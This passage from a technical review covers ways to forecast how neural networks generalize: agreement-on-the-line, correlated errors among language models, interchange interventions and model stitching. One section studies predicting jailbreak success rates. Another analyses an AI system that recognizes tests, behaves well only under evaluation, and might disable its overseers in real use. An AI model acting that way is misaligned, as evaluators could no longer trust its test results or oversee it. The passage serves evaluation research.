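| Small photographs with added fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| Satellite images from other places and times | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Wildlife photographs from other camera traps | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 5.0 |
| Tissue images from other laboratories | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 5.5 |

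Another method, based on each network's confidence, was nearly as accurate on the first three shifts and better on the re-collected ImageNet. But its errors reached 12 points on the last two shifts, and a user could not have detected this from its results. With agreement-on-the-line, the user can see without labels that the agreement points don't form a clear line, which means the estimates are unreliable.

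Baek and colleagues don't have an explanation for the pattern. In other kinds of model, such as random forests, agreement falls on a different line from accuracy, so the pattern doesn't hold for classifiers in general. For the lines to match, two networks' agreement must drop on the new inputs by about as much as their accuracy does. If the networks all made the same new mistakes, their agreement would stay high while their accuracy dropped, and the method would overestimate their accuracy.

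This is a danger with fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tried three ways of making such copies differ: starting each with a different random final layer, shuffling the training data, and training each on a different tenth of the data. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true score.

| Source of variety | Corrupted photographs | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs from a new source |
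|---|---|---|---|
| Random final layer | 15% | 3% | 12% |
| Order of the data | 37% | 10% | 15% |
| Subset of the data | 36% | 14% | 16% |

Only the random final layer reliably made the two lines match. With the other methods, the copies agreed nearly as often on new inputs as on familiar ones. For language tasks, the lines also matched when the fine-tuned models started from different pretrained models.

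Higher accuracy on familiar data can even go with lower accuracy on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 classifiers on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. They also corrupted each label with a probability of one half. The relation between the two accuracies was negative among networks that had memorized all the training labels. It was positive without the corrupted labels, or when training stopped before the network had memorized them. Sanyal and colleagues reason that a network needs irrelevant features to memorize wrong labels, so its answers change when a shift alters those features. In their simulations, more training data made the problem worse.

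Even where the pattern holds, it predicts average accuracy, not the answer to any particular input. Two networks that both have an estimated accuracy of 81 percent could give different answers on 38 percent of the inputs. The method doesn't require labels for the new inputs, but it does require running the networks on a sample of them, so it can't forecast behavior in a situation that has yet to arise. It also would not have helped with the 79 question-forming models, because every pair agrees on all the familiar sentences. The probit of 100 percent is infinite, so no line can be fitted.

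### Shared mistakes among language models

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as a match even when they are different wrong answers. This makes little sense for a multiple-choice test with ten options. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore introduced a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as error consistency, but a match now requires the same option. For questions with k options, the agreement expected by chance is

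p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

because two models that are both wrong will pick the same wrong option one time in k − 1 if they choose at random. CAPA can also use the probabilities that the models assign to every option instead of just their top choices.

The two models with 80 percent accuracy and an error consistency of 0.22 are both wrong on 7.5 percent of the items. With four options per question, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. Their CAPA is 0.28 if they always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, and 0.06 if they never do.

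Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity increased with accuracy on both benchmarks they used, and in all 14 subjects of the larger one. The effect of a shared developer was less consistent. Before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, two Falcon models with different architectures were more similar to each other (0.06) than either was to Transformers from two other developers (0.01 to 0.04). After tuning, the similarity between the Falcon models was 0.11, but the one built on the Transformer architecture was more similar to the other developers' Transformers (0.17 and 0.16).

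Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, asked how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. They took results from two leaderboards and used regression to estimate each factor's separate contribution.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard (349 models) | HELM leaderboard (71 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
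| Average agreement | 42% | 60% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of having the same architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, accuracy was therefore a much better guide to shared mistakes than the developer's name. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A profile can apparently point to a relationship that the documentation doesn't mention.

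These similarities help predict how well models will do when they work together. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a second experiment, small models labeled data to train larger ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where its mistakes had initially overlapped less with the small model's. The correlation between initial overlap and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy.

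Choosing models from different families is a common way to avoid shared mistakes, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

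If both error rates are 20 percent, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint error rate from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15 percent reduces it more, to 6.8 percent.

The correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who used probes to read the verdicts of 15 open-weight models. The average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families than within them. For individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so knowing that two models come from different families does little to predict how many errors they share.

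### How much agreement to expect by chance

All of these corrections assume that chance agreement depends only on the models' accuracies. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose half the items are easy and the two models with 80 percent accuracy always get them right, while each model has a 60 percent chance of getting each of the other items right. If their mistakes on the hard items are unrelated, they will match on all the easy items and on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the hard ones, or 76 percent overall. Their error consistency would be 0.25, slightly more than in the original example, even though the only thing they have in common is that the same items are hard for them.

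Jo and colleagues reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards with a baseline that accounts for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess correlation between models disappeared, and in some cases it turned slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had found that similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions, and concluded that difficulty did not explain the trend with capability. But their check still used the accuracy-only baseline within each level of difficulty.

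Correcting for difficulty can hide similarity, because the only evidence that a question is hard is that many models get it wrong. If all the models in a study share a blind spot, the analysis will treat it as difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 random forests, models that each combine many decision trees. The forests appeared unrelated when analyzed by themselves, and their similarity became visible only when the comparison included other kinds of model. Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the leaderboard models are independent or so alike that the method fails to detect their similarity.

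The right baseline depends on the prediction. We can use the uncorrected overlap to predict whether a second model will miss the same questions as the first, because the reason they both miss them doesn't matter. The reason matters when the questions change, because difficulty should affect most competent models, related or not, while mistakes caused by shared training data should appear mainly in models trained on that data.

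### Predicting susceptibility from a model's neighbors

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to produce something it is supposed to refuse. Measuring how often jailbreaks succeed against a model can take thousands of prompts, and developers have to repeat the work whenever they change the model or its instructions. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, May 2026) tested whether a small profile could replace most of this work.

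Helm and colleagues sent prompts to models from 24 providers, embedded the responses and calculated the distance between every two models. They placed each model as a point in an eight-dimensional space that roughly preserves these distances. They could then estimate a new model's jailbreak rate from its position and the known rates of models already in the space. In each of 200 random splits of 79 models, they treated 50 as known and 29 as new.

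One task was to find the most susceptible quarter of the models. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a predictor finds most of the susceptible models with few false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.25, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

| Prompts sent to the new model | Position in the space | Position combined with the new model's own jailbreak rate on those prompts |
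|---|---|---|
| 10 | not reported here | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With only five prompts, position alone scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for counting how many of the five succeeded. The neighbors were most useful in this range. The direct count made up 17 percent of the combined estimate with one prompt and 84 percent with 50, by which point the count alone did about as well as the combined estimate. A full evaluation used 2,622 prompts.

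Helm and colleagues repeated the test on 100 configurations of one small model. The configurations differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Jailbreak rates ranged from 22 to 80 percent. The combined estimate scored 0.62 with five prompts, 0.73 with ten and 0.86 with 50, so sharing weights did not make the configurations easier to tell apart.

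Positions calculated from harmless prompts predicted jailbreak rates about as well as positions from a typical category of harmful prompts. This is some of the best evidence that a profile on one kind of input can predict behavior on another. But the prediction depends on a relationship that holds across existing models. A new model trained in an unusual way could answer harmless prompts like its neighbors and harmful ones quite differently. The positions also predict only an average jailbreak rate, not which prompts would succeed.

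### Inputs that make models disagree

Two studies differ widely on how similar Claude's and Gemini's errors are. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between their errors on 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although some of the answers may have been in their training data. The studies measured errors differently, but the contrast is a reminder that a similarity score describes two models on a particular set of inputs.

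However long a profile is, it can't separate two models that give the same answer to every input in it, as networks A and B do on their training data. It needs inputs on which they disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, developed a way to find such inputs automatically. To make an image that model A sees as a 7 and model B sees as a 3, they maximize the smallest of four numbers:

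- the probability A gives to 7
- one minus the probability A gives to 3
- the probability B gives to 3
- one minus the probability B gives to 7

If A gives 0.9 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while B gives 0.8 to 3 and 0.1 to 7, the score is 0.8. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score. The random start can matter. For networks A and B, the squared difference between the outputs is 25x₂², which is flat at x₂ = 0, where all the training inputs lie, so a search that started from one of them would never move.

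Golan and colleagues applied this to nine models that classify handwritten digits. Such models disagree little or not at all on ordinary test digits, but the search found images on which each pair confidently disagreed. At least one model in the pair must be wrong about such an image, so nobody has to decide what it really shows. The method can also help when the models judge similarity. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) found that specially chosen pairs of faces could establish which of six networks best predicted people's judgments, while randomly chosen pairs could not.

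Controversial inputs show that two models can differ, but they don't show how often the models will. Many of the digit images looked meaningless to people and would never occur in normal use. A failed search doesn't prove that two models are equivalent, since it may have stopped too early or started in the wrong place. The method is most useful to a forecaster as a warning. If a short search finds realistic inputs on which two models disagree, their agreement on a standard test is a poor basis for substituting one for the other.

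### Systems that recognize tests

Predicting behavior from a profile requires that a system behave during the test as it would elsewhere. A system that can tell when someone is testing it, as models increasingly can, might not. Suppose that x₂ in the example of networks A and B stands for a sign of real use that is absent from every test. The two networks then have identical profiles on any number of tests but behave differently as soon as people start using them. Helm and colleagues' method would place a system that behaves well only during tests among the well-behaved models whose answers it matches.

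One reply is to build profiles from real use. Measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers, so a developer can compare two systems on requests from actual users, which contain whatever signs mark real use. This works for common situations but not for rare and dangerous ones, such as an agent's first opportunity to disable its overseers, because ordinary records contain no examples of them.

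Testers can also compare a system with itself by giving it the same task with and without features that suggest a test. If its behavior changes, its test results are a poor guide to how it behaves in real use. If its behavior doesn't change, the testers have ruled out only the features they varied.

Another reply is that a system is unlikely to recognize every test. If it mistakes 5 percent of tests for real use, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it recognizes all of 200 tests is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000. But a system that misbehaves only when it is nearly certain that nobody is testing it would make far fewer such mistakes. If it mistook one test in 200 for real use, it would have a 37 percent chance of getting through 200 tests without misbehaving. Such a system would also behave well in real use whenever it was in doubt, so making tests and real use hard to tell apart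 has some value even if the tests never reveal any misbehavior.

Even with these replies, testers can't infer from matching profiles alone that two systems will behave alike outside testing. A difference between profiles is evidence that the systems differ, but a system that recognizes tests would also produce a match. To find out whether signs of testing affect a system's answers, researchers can look for where those signs influence its computation and intervene there.

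## Sharing the same internal mechanism

Comparing two networks' activity cannot show that they reach their answers through the same steps, because activity can contain information that has no effect on the output. Researchers therefore change part of the activity and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. In most settings, a test of this kind on one language model predicted correct answers on unfamiliar inputs better than the model's confidence did. There is less evidence on whether two models with the same mechanism generalize alike.

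### Copying one variable between two runs

Suppose a network has two hidden units, x₁ and x₂, and its output is x₁. A probe can read x₂ perfectly from the hidden layer, but changing x₂ never changes the output. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that a probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers replace part of its activity with activity from another input and see whether the output changes.

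An interchange intervention does this for one variable of a proposed algorithm. Take the question of whether an item's price falls between two bounds. A simple algorithm computes L, which is true if the price is above the lower bound, and U, which is true if it is below the upper bound. It answers yes if both are true. The test for L has four steps:

1. Run the network on a source question, such as whether $7 is between $5 and $10, and record the activity that supposedly holds L. Here L and U are both true.
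2. Run it on a base question, such as whether $3 is between $5 and $10. L is false and U is true, so the answer is no.
3. Run the base question again, but replace the activity for L with the recorded activity.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's. L is now true and U is still true, so the answer should change to yes.

The output would also change to yes if the copied activity held the final answer instead of L. A base question about $12 can distinguish these possibilities, because L is already true for $12 and U is false. Copying L from the source should leave the answer at no, while copying the final answer would change it to yes.

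Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. On a yes-or-no task, even a wrong proposal can match about half the time by chance.

A variable rarely occupies a single neuron. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for a direction in the activity, or a set of directions, that holds it. With one direction u of length 1, the intervention replaces the base activity h_base with

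h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base)u

For example, suppose u is (0.6, 0.8), the base activity is (2, 1) and the source activity is (10, 0). The component along u is 2 in the base and 6 in the source. The swap raises the base's component to 6, giving (2, 1) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, 4.2), and leaves the component at right angles to u unchanged. DAS adjusts u by gradient descent until the outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

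### Predicting whether a model will be correct

In 2025, Huang and colleagues asked whether a mechanism found on familiar inputs could predict a model's mistakes on unfamiliar ones. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on five tasks:

- judging whether a price falls within a range
- identifying which of two people receives an object, given a sentence that repeats the other person's name
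- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books

For each task they made two changes that lowered accuracy without changing the correct procedure. They compared four kinds of predictor:

- Confidence scores use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own output.
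- Correctness probes learn from examples of right and wrong answers to read correctness off the model's activity.
- Value probes learn to read a variable such as L, and treat an unclear reading as a sign of error.
- Counterfactual simulation checks whether a variable's activity still works when copied into another run.

Suppose the new question is whether 7 lira is between 5 and 10 lira. Counterfactual simulation copies the activity that should represent L from this question into familiar questions that the model answered correctly. In a familiar question where L was false and U was true, the answer should change from no to yes. The method repeats this for both L and U across many familiar questions, then scores the new question by how often the model's outputs match the algorithm's. If the lira sign has disrupted the comparison, the copied activity should often fail to produce the expected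 change.

Anyone who knows the price algorithm can work out the right answer, so this task is useful mainly as a test case. The method could save more work on factual questions. In the city task, for example, the proposed algorithm specifies only that the model retrieves a country and then states it, and the model's own answer can serve as the expected output.

The table gives AUC-ROC for seven of the ten shifts. The confidence column shows the best of four versions, and the probe reads the last token of the prompt.

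| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira instead of dollars | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese instead of American | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
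| MMLU: an added misleading option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The other three changes added typos to the price questions, reworded the name questions and relabeled the MMLU options. Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten settings, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84 percent higher than that of earlier methods.

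Counterfactual simulation's advantage grew with the size of the shift. In one set of city prompts, the worked examples all came from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly dropped, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy dropped much further and the score for confidence fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

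The method had no clear advantage on MMLU. On familiar questions it scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for confidence, and with the misleading option it scored only 0.04 higher than confidence. Huang and colleagues point out that questions about international law and abstract algebra share little except the multiple-choice format, so the proposed algorithm covers only choosing an option.

Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on each new question, then again on every familiar question that receives the copied activity. It therefore can't forecast behavior on inputs that nobody has yet, but it can flag probable mistakes when the inputs are available and the correct answers aren't.

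### Why good predictors fail after a shift

The correctness probe at the last token scored 0.955 on familiar price questions and 0.627 after the currency changed. On the name task, rewording the question lowered its score from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing.

A feature can track correctness without helping to produce the answer. If a model makes most of its mistakes on prices that include cents, a probe could predict mistakes by detecting cents. But detecting cents wouldn't help predict a different kind of mistake caused by a new currency sign. Huang and colleagues found many places in the model where activity predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but only a few where it still did so after the inputs shifted. Those few were places where interventions changed the model's answers.

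Training a probe on the right activity isn't enough either. The score of a correctness probe trained on the activity that holds L and U also fell, from 0.955 to 0.693, after the change of currency. The probe learns whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training examples, whereas counterfactual simulation tests whether the activity still plays its role in computing the answer. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily even when it goes on to answer incorrectly.

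### The same circuit in a new format

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found related evidence in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 language models problems such as "44 + 22" and the same problems written out in English, Spanish or Italian words. Median accuracy was 87 percent with numerals, 36 percent in English, 18 percent in Spanish and 7 percent in Italian.

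For each model and format, they estimated how much each unit contributes to the model's preference for its answer to 44 + 22 over its answer to 44 − 22. The 1 percent of units that contribute most form the circuit for that format. The overlap between two circuits is the number of units in both divided by the number in either. Overlap with the numeral circuit averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, compared with about 0.005 expected for two random sets of this size. Across models, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was 0.75 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, though the Italian result could be due to chance with only 13 models.

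On individual problems, circuit use predicted failure better than success. A model almost always got the answer wrong when it barely used its numeral circuit on a problem written in words. When it did use the circuit, it was more likely to be right but still often failed, presumably because other steps can go wrong too.

Uncertainty about the next token, a simpler measure, predicted correctness as well as the circuit did, or better. In the one model where de Varda and colleagues compared the two, the circuit accounted for 11.0 percent of the variation in correctness in English, and uncertainty for 11.9 percent. In Spanish, the figures were 5.3 and 20.4 percent. The circuit still added information in all three languages, but someone who wanted only a forecast would start with uncertainty.

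### From one model to two

Huang and colleagues' results allow someone who knows the algorithm for a task to predict whether a single model will be correct. The results do not show that two models with the same mechanism will generalize alike. The models will agree on a new input if both apply the correct algorithm, but if one or both stop applying it, the results do not show whether they will make the same mistake.

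A mechanism shared on familiar inputs predicts agreement on new ones only if it carries over to them, and networks A and B show that it may not. Copying the hidden unit's value from one training input to another has exactly the same effect in both networks, so both have an IIA of 1 for the algorithm "output x₁". They still give different answers on the new input (1, 1).

Models with different mechanisms do sometimes generalize differently. Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to track the order of a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. The models learned one of two algorithms, and chance strongly influenced which one. One algorithm combines neighboring rearrangements, then combines the results, and so on, so eight rearrangements take three rounds. The other first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, then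 uses a process similar to the first algorithm to find the right order among the rest. Models seem to have trouble doing this second step reliably, and accuracy on long sequences sometimes differed greatly depending on which algorithm a model had learned.

In other cases, different mechanisms give the same answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. Both of the networks they examined most closely place the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock, but they use the circle differently:

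- The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the result.
- The Pizza algorithm takes the point midway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center, so the line identifies the sum.

The Pizza algorithm has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. If each number t sits at the angle wt, the algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

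Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so two networks that answer them all correctly can't disagree. But their algorithms predict what happens when researchers damage the networks. With one circle left, the Pizza network was right 33 percent of the time and failed at particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. With three circles, it was right 91 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the Clock network.

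McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a different set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. Similarly, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Whether two networks have "the same mechanism" therefore depends on the level of description. The abstract description is enough to predict their answers, but predicting how they fail when damaged requires the more detailed one.

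A feature can also predict which rule a model follows without causing the model to follow it. In the parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads (units that each distribute attention over the string) that distinguish violations, the positions where closing marks outnumber the opening marks so far, from other positions. Some of these heads always attended more to violations, while others switched between favoring violations and favoring other positions, depending on how the string ended. Networks with either type of head on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues then forced all heads to spread their attention evenly. Accuracy under the nesting rule fell in networks whose heads always favored violations but rose in networks whose heads switched, so the switching heads had been interfering with the rule they predicted.

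This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features are the most robust, because the two studies predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict whether one model's computation works on a particular input, so they need the features that cause the model's output. Li and colleagues predict which rule a model learned, which a by-product of learning that rule can also reveal.

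Interventions on familiar inputs can also fail to reveal which mechanisms matter on new ones. Evening out the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup circuits that compensate on familiar strings but are unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

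### Joining two networks

Model stitching compares two networks without requiring researchers to propose an algorithm. Almudévar and Ortega used it on image classifiers. A small trained map joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, and the original weights stay fixed. If the combined network works well, the second network can use the first network's representations.

Ordinary stitching can overstate how alike two networks are. Suppose a colored pixel in each training picture indicates the class, and the front network has learned to use only that pixel. The end network has learned to recognize animals and vehicles by their appearance. The map between them only has to convert the front network's activity for the cat pixel into the activity that the end network associates with cats. The combined network then classifies pictures with the pixel correctly, although its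 two halves come from networks that rely on different evidence. On pictures without the pixel, the front network by itself would be close to chance.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) developed a stricter version in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. For each training picture, they adjust random noise until the front network represents the noise almost exactly as it represents the picture. They then train the map on these synthetic images, using the end network's responses to them as the target. If the front network uses only the pixel, a synthetic image made from a cat picture needs to match the picture only there. The end network won't recognize a cat in that image, so the map learns the wrong translation and fails on real pictures.

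Researchers stitched four front networks into the same image classifier: the classifier itself, a copy trained from a different seed, a network that first learned without labels, and one that relied on the colored pixel. With ordinary stitching, all four scored as highly similar to the classifier in the deep layers. With the stricter version, similarity fell more sharply the more the front network's training differed from the classifier's, and it dropped to chance for the pixel network.

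In ordinary stitching, the map also learned to use colored pixels as clues when its training pictures contained them, even though they were new to both networks. The stricter version largely avoided this.

The pixel experiment is useful for forecasting because both networks classify marked pictures well but behave very differently on unmarked ones. The stricter test detected this difference without using unmarked pictures. However, Athanasiadis and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check their scores against. They also didn't test whether pairs with high scores make the same mistakes after a shift.

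### Objections to mechanistic explanations

One objection is that several mechanisms can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions, such as detecting that exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks were small enough that the researchers could check every candidate explanation. Several algorithms had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the same network, and a single algorithm could fit in several places in the network.

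The problem gets worse if researchers may use any mapping between a network's activity and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. DAS avoids this by allowing only linear mappings, which assumes that networks encode variables linearly.

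Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, which is to require only that an explanation make good predictions or allow people to control the network. A forecaster doesn't have to choose between two explanations that predict the same answers on every input of interest, and can test them on the inputs where their predictions differ. An overly flexible mapping could fit the familiar data perfectly and still fail such a test.

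A single model may also use several mechanisms for what people consider one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits in variants of the same task, including the name task. A circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behavior on another. All three models studied had pairs of name-task variants where neither variant's circuit worked for the other. Researchers would need to check several versions of a task before concluding that two models use the same mechanism for it.

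Another objection is that someone has to guess the algorithm in advance. Stitching avoids this, and so does the method in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), which makes variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behavior on the task. If two models use the same algorithm, a variant of the first should resemble the second about as often as it resembles the first. The score is 1 when the models are indistinguishable in this way and 0 when each variant always resembles its own original more.

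Sun and Toneva tried this on networks built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates, and all the networks were at least 96 percent accurate. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the name task, pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 across families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. To use the method, researchers must know which parts of a model don't matter for the task.

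The third objection is that people understand only small parts of large models. Huang and colleagues reply that a partial account can be enough, as in the city task, where the assumed algorithm was little more than "retrieve the country, then state it". But the MMLU results suggest that the advantage is small at best when the account covers only the format of the answer, and many practical questions about large models are more like MMLU than the price task.

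Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretations should make predictions that could turn out wrong. In one of their examples, a neuron might respond to "doctor" or to "male", and only predictions for new inputs can settle which. They rate four common families of interpretability methods on whether the methods' claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and find that none currently meets all three criteria.

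The same standard could apply to claims about pairs of models. Researchers could use familiar inputs to judge which models share an algorithm, predict which pairs will agree after a shift, and then run the models to test those predictions. Sun and Toneva's score would suit the first step, but they did not use it to predict how models generalize.

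## Sharing architecture, starting weights and training data

Comparing two models' mechanisms requires access to their internal activity and often a guess at the algorithm they use. Finding out how the models were made can be much easier, because developers often publish a model's architecture and sometimes its training data. Using this information also doesn't require running the models on new inputs, so it could support a forecast about conditions that nobody has seen yet. The forecast would assume that systems of the same kind behave alike.

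"The same kind of system" has several parts:

- the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections
- the size, or number of weights
- the starting weights, which are random before pretraining and already pretrained before fine-tuning
- the training data
- the order of the training data
- the fine-tuning run, including the random starting weights of any layer added for the new task

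Researchers can hold most of these fixed and change one or two at a time.

### One pretrained model, fine-tuned 100 times

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT 100 times on the same examples, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Ding and colleagues later used these copies to test similarity scores.

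On familiar kinds of sentence, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93 percent of the time on average. Their scores varied much more on the stress test, where shared words misleadingly suggest that one sentence follows from another.

| A false inference from the test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 66% |
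| "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" implies "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 76% |
| "The student was stopped by the doctor" implies "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 4% |

Across all five types of sentence in this category, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent, where guessing would score 50.

Shared origin predicted the copies' behavior well on the passive sentences in the last row, where every copy failed, but poorly on sentences with the subject and object swapped, where the copies differed. Someone who knew only the copies' history could not have predicted which sentences they would differ on.

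### Two ways to fail on new data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why some failures are common to all copies and others are not. Sometimes a wrong rule gives accurate answers on the training data. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ink predicted cancer in the training photographs, so any model trained for accuracy on them would tend to use it, and all copies would fail on photographs without ink.

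In other cases the training procedure is underspecified, meaning it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data. Chance determines which one it produces, so models trained the same way can fail differently, and one model's failures are then weak evidence about another's.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in random seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9 percent on ImageNet (standard deviation 0.1 points) and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated images (standard deviation 2.4 points). Two of these classifiers disagreed on about 25 percent of ordinary photographs and 51 percent of photographs showing the same classes of object in unusual settings.

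The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger pretrained classifier. These copies disagreed less, on 9 and 25 percent of the same two sets, partly because they were more accurate. Their disagreement still more than doubled on the unusual photographs.

Ten classifiers for an eye disease, which differed only in fine-tuning seed, also varied more in accuracy on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for every familiar camera type but differed in reliability on the new one.

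### Changing the architecture, the data or the size

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, varied architecture and training data separately. Their networks classified two objects in a picture as identical or different. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which combines small local patterns in an image, and ViT-B/16 is a Transformer. Both had learned to match pictures with captions before fine-tuning. The table shows average accuracy on the three kinds of object absent from each network's fine-tuning data.

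| Objects used in fine-tuning | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 83.9% | 97.8% |
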